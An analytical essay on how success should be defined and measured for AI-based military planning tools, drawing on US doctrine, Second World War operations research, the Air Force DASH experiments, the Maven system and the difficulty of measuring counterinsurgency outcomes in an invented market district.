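# Defining success for AI-based military planning tools

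## Planning software, military objectives and irregular warfare

AI planning tools are programs that generate, compare or recommend military plans for people to approve. Staffs call each candidate plan a course of action, and any tool that ranks them needs a rule for telling better outcomes from worse ones. Suppose a brigade planner asks such a tool for the best way to "secure" a rural district where insurgents tax the market traders and run their own court. "Secure" could mean that nobody attacks a patrol for thirty days, that soldiers hold every road junction, that the insurgents have left the district, or that residents take their disputes to the official court. These meanings favour different plans. Flooding the district with troops would probably do well on the first two and might do badly on the last. A subordinate who gets a vague order can ask what the commander wants, but software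 applies a definition that somebody put into it or that it acquired in training.

### How a staff plans, and where software enters

Armed forces already have a procedure for turning a vague aim into a plan. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual that the Air Land Sea Space Application Center wrote for all the US services, describes the American version. Planning starts when a headquarters receives its mission and the staff records the present situation as a baseline for measuring later change. If the mission is to secure the borders of a country that proxy forces have attacked for two years, the data from those two years are the baseline. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the operation must achieve and which tasks would achieve it. Officers then develop several courses of action, test each one in a wargame against the enemy's likely responses, and compare the results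 by weighting attributes that the commander has chosen. The commander approves one course of action, and the staff writes the order.

Assessment begins alongside planning and continues through the operation. The staff collects information, judges whether the plan is working and recommends changes. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of US joint planning doctrine, also includes estimating how effective a plan would be as circumstances change. Planning software mostly offers help with that estimate, before any forces move.

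Planners could use software at each of these steps. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide planning into mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and decision, and match AI techniques to each. In their design, a language model reads the operation plan during mission analysis, while other models combine images, text and sensor data into a picture of the terrain and the enemy. Wargaming models then test the options in a level of detail that depends on the size of the unit. They warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's course of action will carry through into every friendly plan built on it. A wrong definition of success would carry through in the same way. The final step in their design selects the course of action that best achieves mission success at the least risk, so someone must already have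 defined success.

This is a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that secrecy leaves few public technical details or trials of complete systems. Two of its authors work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

### Tools that search, tools that draft, tools that recommend

The phrase "AI planning tool" covers software that works in quite different ways, and a definition of success enters each kind differently.

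Optimisers and reinforcement-learning agents try a plan in a simulated district, get a score, change the plan and try again, perhaps many thousands of times. Somebody must first define success as a numerical score, so the definition is at least open to inspection.

Language models draft plans in prose. A planner can give one the higher headquarters' order, a map description and the commander's intent (a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state) and ask for three courses of action, without anyone having to write a formula that defines success. But its plans still favour some outcomes over others, partly because of how the request is worded and partly because of training that the planner never sees.

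Data platforms combine feeds from many sources in one display and recommend a target, or a weapon or unit to assign to it. The standard for a recommendation can be narrow, such as whether an available aircraft carries a suitable munition and can arrive in time. It need not include whether striking the target would benefit the surrounding district.

Actual products combine these. Park and colleagues cite a report that the US military integrated Anthropic's language model Claude into the Maven data platform, where it helped analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets.

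### The words doctrine uses for success

US joint doctrine defines terms for the planner's problem, and ALSSA collects the current definitions. "Purpose" has no separate entry but appears as half of the definition of a mission. The right-hand column applies all six terms to the invented district.

| Term | Meaning in joint doctrine | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A specific action that a proper authority assigns to a person or organisation | Patrol the market road every day with the local police |
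| Purpose | The reason for the task; the two together make up the mission | So that traders can reach the market without paying the insurgents |
| Objective | The clear, decisive and attainable goal of an operation | Insurgents no longer collect taxes anywhere in the district by October |
| End state | The set of conditions that defines achievement of the commander's objectives | The district council and its police govern the whole district without foreign troops |
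| Measure of performance | An indicator of how well a unit carries out an action | Patrols completed each week, against the number planned |
| Measure of effectiveness | An indicator of change in the state of a system, from repeated observations | Monthly change in the share of traders who report paying the insurgents |

Mission accomplishment, on these definitions, takes both the task and the purpose. The unit could run every patrol on schedule while the insurgents simply move their tax collectors from the road to the traders' homes. ALSSA gives three ways for this gap to open: the task was the wrong one, the unit did it badly, or the enemy found a counter. It adds that measures of performance are usually simple to choose and measures of effectiveness usually hard. (Anyone reading older manuals should know that joint doctrine redefined both terms in July 2017.)

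The formal definition of a measure of effectiveness refers to change in a system over time but not to the objective. Staffs link the two by listing each measure under an effect and each effect under an objective, but this does not guarantee that the measures fit the objective. In one of ALSSA's own examples, the objective is air superiority over a capital city, and the supporting effect is to reduce enemy air forces there to under 30 per cent. None of the five measures of effectiveness listed under that effect counts enemy aircraft, and one counts contacts with forces of platoon size or larger, which looks like a leftover from a ground operation. Software that used this list as written would rank air plans partly by the number of contacts with ground troops.

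ALSSA offers a procedure for turning a vague end state into something observable. The staff asks whether a statement is specific enough to guide subordinate units and, if it is, what they would need to know to tell whether it is coming true, and whether observation can answer that. In the worked example, a headquarters wants a partner country to have professional, self-sustaining security institutions. That is too vague, so the assessors break it into five objectives. One of these, that security forces are properly trained, is still too vague, and they break it down twice more before they reach statements that they can turn into questions and then into indicators. ALSSA advises against jumping straight to indicators, because staffs who do so end up with a long list and no idea how its items are related.

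The planner should put "secure the district" through the same procedure. But at each split, the assessors decide that achieving all the parts would be enough to achieve the whole. That is a judgement about how the world works, and writing it as an outline does not test it.

### Objective functions, rewards and proxies

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a score so that software can rank plans. A staff that weights the commander's chosen attributes and adds them up has more or less written one already. For the district, a simple version might be:

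score = w₁ × (percentage fall in attacks) + w₂ × (percentage-point rise in traders travelling untaxed)

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each result matters. Suppose a simulation predicts that Plan A, a series of large sweeps, will cut attacks by 40 per cent and free an extra 5 per cent of traders from the tax. Plan B, a chain of small police posts, will cut attacks by 15 per cent and free an extra 25 per cent of traders. With a weight of 0.8 on attacks and 0.2 on the tax, Plan A scores 33 and Plan B scores 17. If the weights are swapped, Plan B scores 23 and Plan A scores 12. The district and the forecasts are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because of a decision about what matters, which someone made before the software ran.

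Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. The agent, here a program that controls simulated units, takes an action; the simulation moves on a step and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's way of choosing actions so that the total reward it can expect goes up. In the usual formulation that total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Even this technical-looking setting bears on what success means. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 180 days later counts for about 16 per cent of its face value. An agent trained on those terms will lean towards quick results such as seized weapons over a court that opens in six months, unless the designer sets the later reward high enough to make up for it. How designers set such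 values in practice is a subject of its own.

The end state was self-government without foreign troops, and both quantities in the district formula are proxies for it, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people want. Most measures of effectiveness are also proxies, and staffs have long worked with them. An officer who sees attacks fall can ask whether the insurgents have lost or are only resting. When a proxy is part of an objective function, however, the software uses it to select which plans the officer sees, and a flaw in the proxy affects every comparison the software makes.

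Military doctrine has varied on how far to rely on numbers. *Command and Control in a Counterinsurgency Environment*, a chapter from an older US Army manual, leaves leaders and staffs to define success for each task, but recommends quantitative criteria where the situation permits, on the grounds that they reflect reality more accurately than subjective ones. ALSSA is more cautious, noting that choosing which number to collect takes a good deal of judgement and that asking local commanders and partners may be the only way to learn some things, such as how many sanctuaries the enemy has. Their opinions carry a higher risk of bias. Software can use an opinion once someone has coded it, for example as a rating from 1 to 5, but the rating then looks as reliable as a count of patrols.

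### What irregular warfare means

The district is a case of irregular warfare, a kind of conflict in which influence, legitimacy and control of a population matter more than destroying an army, and which often involves non-state or proxy forces. This is a working description; the official US definition is in the Department of Defense's *Irregular Warfare* (2025), an instruction that took effect on 29 September 2025 and replaced a 2014 directive. It covers campaigns by states and non-state actors to "assure or coerce" states or other groups through indirect, non-attributable or asymmetric activities. Indirect activities work through intermediaries such as allies or proxies, and non-attributable ones conceal who is behind them. Asymmetric activities typically arise where a gross disparity in power pushes the weaker side towards methods like insurgency or disinformation, though a stronger side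 may also use them when the losses or expense of a direct approach would be too great.

Earlier definitions of irregular warfare centred on the population. Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part One*, summarise the 2008 version as a violent struggle between state and non-state actors for influence over a relevant population, and object that irregular warfare is not always violent. Small Wars Journal points out that, after the 2018 National Defense Strategy turned towards competition with other major powers, wording that set states against non-state actors seemed to exclude irregular warfare between states, which was common during the Cold War. A 2020 annex to that strategy broadened the definition but still described a struggle "to influence populations and affect legitimacy" (quoted in the Irregular Warfare Center's *What is Irregular Warfare?*).

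The present wording is older than the 2025 instruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) attributes nearly the same sentence to Joint Publication 1, the senior manual of US joint doctrine, so the instruction seems to have brought departmental policy into line with existing doctrine.

The older definitions of irregular warfare were in one respect more useful for someone building a planning tool, because they named what the two sides were fighting over. The current definition lists methods, which don't show what winning looks like. Elsewhere in the instruction, the Department of Defense does describe the stakes. It refers to eroding an adversary's legitimacy, influence and political will, bolstering those of allies, and using force for purposes other than physical domination. The instruction also makes the assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity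 conflict responsible for developing measures of effectiveness and performance for irregular warfare, but someone still has to find an indicator of political will.

### What is in use in late 2026

Maven Smart System, a data platform made by Palantir, is the clearest fielded case. It grew out of a 2017 project to apply machine learning to drone footage, and every US combatant command has it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports, based on Palantir's public demonstrations, that the software draws on more than 150 sources, detects and classifies objects, marks potential targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target.

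*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, before the US campaign against Iran. Tom's Hardware, writing about a March Pentagon memo, put the number of active users at just over 20,000. The two figures may be counts of different things, or the lower one may have been out of date. The memo directed the department to make Maven a program of record, with its own multi-year funding, by the end of September 2026. Officials also make large claims about Maven's speed and output, but neither measures whether it helps to accomplish missions.

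Maven's range is widening. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, he also described an expansion into force disposition, modelling and simulation, and named logistics, readiness and budgeting among the further uses. These are an official's statements about a system that is still expanding, and they are weaker evidence than the functions it has already demonstrated. Modelling and simulation would bring Maven closer to comparing whole courses of action, while its demonstrated functions are closer to matching weapons with targets.

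Outsiders may find the next steps harder to follow. The March memo gave oversight of Maven to Stanley's office, which the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's order. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

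Thunderforge comes closer to full planning, but the public knows less about it. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced the project in March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI, which was to work with Anduril and Microsoft. The announced aim was to use language models and simulation to help staffs draft and wargame plans for whole theatres of operations, starting with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The award notice is evidence of what the department set out to buy, but it does not establish which functions staffs now rely on or how the software would rank plans for a district.

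## Mission success distinguished from output and speed

### Four meanings of success

A year after the brigade in the market district gets its planning tool, a software tester, a battalion commander, the brigade commander and the minister who sent the troops could honestly disagree about whether the tool has been a success. The tester would judge it by whether it produces usable plans quickly and reliably. The battalion commander would look at whether soldiers carried out the task. The brigade commander would look at whether they accomplished the mission, which includes the purpose of the task as well as the task itself. The minister would consider whether the operation served its political aim.

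A planning tool can quickly produce a workable plan that is never carried out. Suppose a tool uses vehicle returns and a map to schedule daily patrols on a market road. In twenty seconds it produces a schedule that covers the road every day without sending any vehicle to two places at once. The tool has worked well, but half the vehicles break down in the second week and the local police stop turning up, so the patrols don't happen.

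Suppose every patrol runs on time. The battalion has done its task, but the traders stay at home because the insurgents have threatened anyone who follows a patrol to market. Or suppose the traders do come and pay nobody, so the brigade has accomplished its mission. The minister had sent the troops to gain time for a peace settlement, but the faction that lost its income from this market was the one most willing to sign, and it walks out of the talks.

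A mission can also succeed because of decisions made at a higher level. A ceasefire agreed in the capital might end the tax in a district where nobody ran patrols, and it would be a mistake to credit the patrol plan, let alone the software that drafted it. Each step away from the tool adds causes that the tool can't influence. It also lengthens the wait for an answer, from perhaps an afternoon for a tester to several years for the minister. That probably explains why most of the published evidence on planning tools concerns how well the tools work.

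### The criterion problem

Operations research uses scientific methods, usually quantitative, to help executives and commanders decide how to run their operations. It became recognised as an activity during the Second World War, and its practitioners soon found that choosing what to measure could be harder than the calculations. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this the criterion problem. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), he describes a criterion as a test of which option to prefer that balances what an operation gains against the effort it takes. In his experience, results were far more sensitive to the choice of criterion than to the choice of mathematical model, yet researchers argued at length about models and picked their criteria casually. Hitch had already complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually adopted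 the first plausible payoff function that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results.

Analysts often cannot directly measure the outcome they want, so they use a proxy. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) gives the example of a company comparing ways to deliver machine parts. The company would like to know how each method would affect its profits over the coming years, but it cannot work that out with confidence, so it looks for something like the cheapest way to guarantee delivery within 48 hours. McKean calls such a criterion a "proximate" indicator. Nor can anyone compare every alternative (the company may never think of air freight), and events outside the analyst's control, such as a decision to move the factory, can change which method is best.

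Hitch's best example is of an analyst who wants to arrange escort ships in a screen around a convoy, and proposes to judge each arrangement by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch points out that the surest way to minimise penetrations is to keep all the ships in harbour. The analyst can rule that out with a constraint, but then the best answer seems to be an extremely dense screen. Dense screens need more escorts, so there will be fewer screens, and it is doubtful whether enough shipping could then cross the Atlantic. Another constraint could deal with that, but Hitch advises distrusting any criterion that needs repeated hedging of this kind to avoid absurd results. A criterion for screens has to be consistent with their purpose, which is to keep war shipping moving.

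It is less clear who should choose the criterion. Hitch criticized analysts who let the customer pick it, a habit he called "authorititis", a word borrowed from the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Morse and Kimball give the executive a larger role in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), which is based largely on their wartime work for the US Navy. They ask whether the right measure of a traffic system is fewer accidents, more traffic or some ratio of the two, and say that the person in charge must help to decide. McKean takes a position between these, in which the client describes the general objectives and the researcher turns them into a usable test because nobody else will. This division seems the most workable for military planning tools, provided the commander gets to see the test.

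Hitch also borrowed Koopman's term "mechanitis" for using machines as a substitute for hard thinking. An analyst who does this writes down every measure he can think of, has the machine optimise for each in turn, and gives all the results to a customer, who ends up more confused than before. A modern planning tool can produce many more plans than the slow computers of 1956, but the officer who receives them still needs a reason to prefer one to another.

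In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, Watts examines historical attempts to choose criteria for strategic decisions and concludes that there is no known general method for choosing them, despite early hopes for operations research, systems analysis and game theory.

### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

Morse and Kimball's account of anti-aircraft guns shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Early in the war, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put guns and gun crews on some of the ships, but this was expensive, and other units needed the guns. A ship typically had a single gun and a crew with little training. People argued for nearly a year over whether to continue the programme. The guns made sailors feel safer but hardly ever hit anything.

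Analysts then went through the records of attacks and found that gunners had shot down the enemy aircraft in only about 4 per cent of them, which seemed a good reason to move the guns elsewhere. They later realised that this was the wrong measure, because the British had installed the guns to protect the ships, and making a pilot flinch helps to do that even if the aircraft gets home. So they compared ships that fired their guns with ships that had no gun or did not use it. Both low-level bombers and dive-bombers were considerably less accurate under fire. Morse and Kimball say that the guns reduced a ship's risk of sinking by a factor of more than two, and that this settled the argument in favour of the guns.

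*OR in the Atlantic*, from the naval history site Naval Gazing, puts a ship's chance of being sunk in a level bombing attack at 25 per cent if it did not fire its guns and 10 per cent if it did. At those rates, the guns would have saved 15 ships in every hundred attacks while bringing down about four aircraft.

The size of this effect calls for some caution because ships were not assigned at random to fire or hold fire. Surprise may keep a crew from firing and also help the bomber hit, so part of the difference could come from whether the crew had warning. Morse and Kimball warn elsewhere in the book that wartime records are observations rather than experiments, and that naive statistics can lead to serious errors. Still, the direction of the result is easy to believe, since gunfire can spoil a pilot's aim.

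Aircraft shot down and plans produced per minute both measure what equipment does, which is easier to observe than the result its buyers wanted. Counting aircraft shot down made useful guns look useless. With planning tools, the opposite mistake is more likely, because a very high output can make a tool look useful before anyone has found out whether the plans help.

Even the number of ships saved was not always an adequate measure of success. Early in the Atlantic war, the Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets that hung from booms to stop torpedoes. In theory, the nets gave 44 per cent protection, after allowing for the mix of German torpedoes and the part of the hull left bare. Morse and Kimball's records cover 25 torpedoed ships fitted with nets, ten of which had them out when they were hit. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships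 with their cargoes. But fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, excluding maintenance, and the nets slowed every ship that used them. The analysts recommended fitting no more.

### Comparing unlike efforts

Counting ships saved also let analysts compare operations whose immediate results had nothing in common. In the second half of 1942, Britain could send aircraft to escort convoys, to bomb the U-boat bases on the Bay of Biscay or to hunt U-boats crossing the bay. A squadron bombing the bases would have had plenty of damage to report, and Morse and Kimball convert that damage into ships saved. About 1,100 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) delayed repairs enough to deprive the Germans of roughly 15 U-boat-months at sea. A U-boat on patrol was then sinking about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one for every hundred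 sorties. The results for the other uses of aircraft were as follows.

| Use of aircraft, July to December 1942 | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | About 30 |
| Hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | About 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | About 1 |

These estimates rest on assumptions, such as how long the Germans needed to replace a lost U-boat, and Morse and Kimball do not treat them as enough to settle the decision. Bombers available for a night raid on the U-boat bases could not necessarily escort a convoy. The estimates also leave out effects on morale, which they thought numbers could not express adequately. They advise treating very different tactics as equivalent unless their results differ by a factor of about three or more.

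Speed could be as misleading a measure as damage. The Allies had a magnetic detector that let an aircraft find a submerged submarine, but only at a range of perhaps 100 yards. Its search rate, the area it covered in a given time, was between a fiftieth and a hundredth of radar's, and crews spent thousands of fruitless hours using it over the North Atlantic. U-boats later began entering the Mediterranean by drifting through the Strait of Gibraltar submerged, so radar could not find them. A magnetic patrol across the narrow strait led to two sinkings in its first two months and a third soon afterwards. After that, no U-boat attempted the passage for more than six months. The patrol would have recorded no sinkings in that period because the slower detector had closed the strait.

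### Suboptimisation

Large organisations divide up their decisions, and each part then needs its own criterion. Hitch called the result suboptimisation, in which a level below the top picks the best option from the narrow range it controls. He thought researchers had to cut problems down to a workable size and could still reach useful conclusions. Suboptimisation becomes a problem when the lower level's criterion conflicts with the aims of the level above.

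McKean gave several civilian examples. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense can reduce the company's profits, because it will turn down worthwhile sales that cost a little more to make. A foreman who tries to minimise rejected parts may do similar harm. A government office may judge itself by letters written per typist. He thought the problem was worse in government, which usually has no equivalent of profit by which to detect a bad departmental measure.

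According to Morse and Kimball, an attack on an Allied convoy sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small. Someone whose job was to limit the losses in each attack would therefore see no benefit in large convoys. The authority responsible for getting ships across the ocean had to look at the percentage lost. In a hypothetical attack that sinks three ships, a convoy of 30 loses 10 per cent and a convoy of 60 loses 5 per cent. Larger convoys also had more escorts, which sank more of the attacking U-boats. When the Allies increased the size of their convoys, U-boat losses became so high relative to the number of ships sunk that the Germans moved their U-boats elsewhere.

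The same conflict could easily arise in the market district. Suppose the brigade's targeting cell has a tool that ranks raids by the probability of capturing an insurgent per hour of helicopter time. By that standard the cell does better every month. But the battalions need shopkeepers to tell them who is collecting the tax, and shopkeepers whose cousins were taken in a raid stop talking. The tool's ranking doesn't account for this loss of information, and the cell's commander will have no reason to notice it if his superiors ask him only about captures.

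McKean adds that the cost of using something is whatever its owner gives up by not using it elsewhere, which applies to almost any planning tool. An idle truck in one department looks free, though another department may have a good use for it. A tool that plans strikes for one headquarters could likewise treat an available tanker aircraft as free and produce an excellent plan that leaves a neighbouring headquarters without fuel. Higher commanders can correct for this by reserving aircraft or by putting a price on them in the software, but both methods require someone to know what the aircraft are worth to everybody else.

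### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force compared planning software with human staffs in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second experiment, DASH 2, used a well-defined problem. Participants received a set of targets and a set of aircraft and weapons, and had to produce detailed courses of action for the strikes. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but Claude also said that not all of the software's plans would work.

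The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It reported 30 times more options than human-only teams produced and accuracy "on par with human performance", after only two weeks of software development. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force projected that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted Claude's measured assessment with the enthusiasm of the press release, in which one colonel said the experiment had proved that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

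DASH 3 asked for more complicated plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* says that the tools took under a minute to produce courses of action across several domains, accounting for risk, fuel, time limits, force make-up and routes. The best tool reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options passed. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said that his team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this sharply with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

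| Experiment and group | Time | Viability or validity |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, human staff | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | Similar to the tools, by the official account |
| DASH 2, AI tools | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | 70 per cent in one case |
| DASH 3, human staff | About 19 minutes | 48 per cent |
| DASH 3, AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97 per cent for the best tool |

These experiments compared AI tools with a human baseline, which most claims about military AI lack. DASH 3 is the stronger result, because the best tool was both faster and more often right. But the headline figures compare the best tool with human performance in general. Comparing the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best, would be fairer. The speed figures are also a little imprecise. The Air Force describes the tools as up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one is a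 cut of about 95 per cent. If human planners in DASH 2 scored about as low as those in DASH 3, then tools "on par" with them would have produced plans that were no good about half the time. This is only a possibility, because the tasks were different.

More plans are not much help to a staff that can't tell good ones from bad. If 70 per cent of a vendor's 6,000 solutions were valid, the other 1,800 would be invalid, with nothing to identify them. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. In practice the software would put forward a handful, so the important questions are whether those are sound and whether officers catch the errors in them.

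Even viability belongs to the tester's level of success. Most of the considerations that the Air Force lists for DASH 3 concern whether a force could carry out the plan, such as whether there is enough fuel and whether the aircraft can get there in time. DASH 2 took the targets as given. A plan could pass all such checks and still call for striking a bridge that the army needed to cross the following week. After DASH 2, Ohlund said he wanted machines in the next experiment to help show risk and "opportunity gain/loss", which moves towards McKean's idea of cost but still leaves out whether the strikes would achieve what the commander wanted.

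### Claims for Maven

The best-known claims for the Maven Smart System are about volume and manpower. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the system, with the goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. People who cite this goal as Maven's measured output are overstating it. Probasco also reported that about 20 people using Maven did work similar to that of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

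Together, the two numbers are a little alarming, because making 1,000 decisions in an hour would leave 20 people 72 seconds for each, even if they did nothing else. That may be enough time to dismiss a duplicate report or confirm a missile launcher in open desert, but far too little to assess a house in a town. The staffing comparison shows a real saving in effort, but Hitch's criterion also requires measuring the gain. One would have to know whether the 20 people chose targets as well as the 2,000 did, and how much work analysts and engineers outside the cell were doing for them.

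The largest number came from the 2026 war with Iran, when US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The count includes every target hit, however it was selected, so it does not isolate Maven's contribution. It also does not show how many of the strikes made a difference to the war. Body counts in Vietnam had the same limitation, although striking a radar site usually has a clearer military effect than adding to a body count.

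In Iran, US forces were fighting a state with air bases, missile launchers and a chain of command, and a large part of their task was to destroy these quickly. In that kind of campaign, the number of targets struck may track progress fairly well for a while. In an irregular campaign like the one in the market district, the insurgents have only a few tax collectors, a judge and some rifles, so a tool that found 1,000 targets there would be labeling residents as targets.

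### The case for measuring speed and viability

Speed and viability are still worth measuring. An air force can test both before a war, repeatedly on the same problem and without hurting anyone. It cannot test mission success that way, because wars are few and the outcome of each depends on many things besides the planning software. Morse and Kimball make much the same argument about their own statistical methods, which worked well on bombing raids and submarine searches because these were numerous, simple and roughly alike. Major battles were too rare and too complicated for these methods, and they expected strategy to remain an art. They also thought that armed forces should run many more carefully measured experiments in peacetime, and DASH is a reasonable example of one.

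A plan must also be viable. One that sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows will not accomplish its mission, so a tool that makes fewer such errors than people do reduces one cause of failure. Speed can matter a great deal when a target will move within minutes or an enemy has just made the existing plan obsolete. A staff that finishes its fuel calculations in a minute may also use the time saved to debate whether the operation is a good idea.

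A planning staff may also use the time saved to produce more plans. Whether speed helps depends on whether planning was the slow step. When British analysts worked out how long the Germans needed to replace a lost U-boat in 1942, they found that the slow step was training the crew, which took about six months, so faster shipyards would have made little difference. A brigade that waits three days for permission to strike, or two months for a reliable informant, gains very little from a plan that arrives 18 minutes sooner. The argument for measuring output and speed therefore supports using these measures to reject bad tools, and perhaps to choose between tools intended for the same narrow job. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a tool that passes will contribute to mission success.

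### What a better test would observe

A better test would begin with a mission instead of a list of targets. Participants would get the task, its purpose and the higher commander's intent, and some problems would have no good solution involving a strike. A tool that can only match weapons to targets would fail those problems, and its buyers should know that. Evaluators would decide in advance what counts as a sound plan and grade the plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.

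Since people approve the plans, the main comparison should be between staffs that have the tool and similar staffs that don't. Testers would measure the time until the commander approved a plan, including time spent checking and correcting it. They would also record how often officers approved a flawed plan, and would include a few deliberately flawed ones to see who noticed. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, officers might become less likely to catch the other 3 per cent, and testers could not detect this by scoring the software alone.

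The testers would then have to play out the approved plan against people who were free to respond to it, over enough turns for the response to matter. The game should also include the headquarters above and beside the one using the tool, because the harm from suboptimisation would appear there. For the market district, the testers would record how many traders came to market, whom they paid, and what happened after the troops left. They would also record the number of patrols, mainly to help explain the other results.

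The results of such a game would still depend on whoever decides how the traders react. If the umpires assume that visible patrols reassure people, plans with many patrols will win whether or not that assumption is true. Only evidence from the field can correct this. To collect it, the brigade would need a baseline from before the tool arrived, similar districts where staffs planned without it, and observers who asked the same questions long enough to see whether any improvement lasted. Even then, the sample would be only a handful of districts, and the insurgents could move between them.

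## Why success is hard to specify in irregular warfare

People who have run or studied counterinsurgency campaigns often complain that nobody can measure success in them. The complaint combines at least six claims, some with much better evidence than others.

1. The end state is political, and allies, the host government and the population disagree about it.
2. Nobody can directly observe what matters most, such as legitimacy or allegiance.
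3. The same indicator can mean opposite things in different places.
4. Effects arrive late, and analysts cannot trace them to a single action.
5. Opponents change their behaviour once they learn what the other side measures.
6. Conditions differ between districts, so totals mislead.

If all six reasons held for every measure, a planning tool could not reliably pick the best course of action using any score that a staff wrote before an operation. If some hold only for certain measures, a careful staff may still be able to write a useful score.

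### Whose end state

The strategy scholar J. Boone Bartholomees treats victory as an assessment people make, not a fact about the battlefield. For an American war, he counts the opinions of the American public, the country's political and military elites, its friends and allies, and the wider world. Griffin (2014), in *Rethinking Victory in Counterinsurgency*, adds the host nation and the adversary, who must also accept the outcome if it is to last.

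The minister who sent troops to the market district may want them home before an election. The government in the capital may want its party loyalists on the district council. Residents may care mostly about getting quick, honest rulings on land disputes, whoever makes them. A council full of party loyalists would please the government but could drive residents back to the insurgents' court.

Even a government that answered to no one else would need to decide how much success it wanted. Griffin cites the Israeli general Yaakov Amidror, who distinguishes total victory, which destroys the insurgent organisation, from temporary victory and from "sufficient" victory, a quiet that lasts only while someone enforces it, as Britain did in Northern Ireland. In *Is Counterinsurgency Politically Possible?*, Connor (2024) defines success as a permanent political resolution and counts Russia's second war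 in Chechnya as a success. Russian firepower essentially destroyed the capital, Grozny, and Moscow then gave the Kadyrov family control of the region in exchange for suppressing the rebels. A planner who adopted Connor's definition without also considering how residents live afterwards could get plans that no democratic government would approve.

Often the intervening power's own officials have not agreed on what success means. Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and retired Marine officer, cites a survey of more than 100 American generals who had served in Vietnam or been involved in the war, in his chapter of the NATO volume *Innovation in Operations Assessment* (Williams, Bexfield and colleagues). The generals' main complaint was that Washington gave them no clear strategic guidance. White (2017) found much the same four decades later in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency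 and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*. The US-led force never became clear about its purpose, so each organisation measured progress towards its own idea of the end state.

A government's vague goal makes success impossible to specify until the government decides what it wants. Disagreement between the parties is harder to resolve, but it is less of an obstacle to specifying success, because a planning tool works for one commander, who can adopt one government's end state and have the software rank plans by it. The residents and the host government still matter to the forecast, because a plan they resist will probably fail. Whether their wishes should also count in the score is a political choice that a programmer should not make.

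### Legitimacy and allegiance

Legitimacy is, roughly, people's acceptance that an authority has the right to govern them. Jost (2026), in *Between Tactical Success and Strategic Failure*, calls it the decisive variable in counterinsurgency and says it is inherently difficult to quantify. She suggests assessing it through public trust in local authorities, patterns of civilian cooperation, recruitment into insurgent groups, and perceptions of security and governance.

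Several of these measures require someone to ask people questions. If a soldier asks a trader about the insurgents, the trader will think about who else is listening, and White mentions many complaints in Afghanistan that interviewing people affected the results. Patrol reports and other operational data take less work to gather because units already collect them. RAND guidance on assessment warns that such data may miss the population's views, and that even methods designed to capture those views may miss them.

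*Designed to Lose*, a spring 2026 Modern War Institute essay by Andrew Rolander, an analyst who supports the US Department of Defense, calls for indicators of the population's alignment based on behaviour instead of attitudes. For the district, one might count how many disputes residents bring to the official court. This is harder to fake than a polite answer to a survey, but a trader who uses the official court because soldiers have shut the other one has not necessarily changed her mind.

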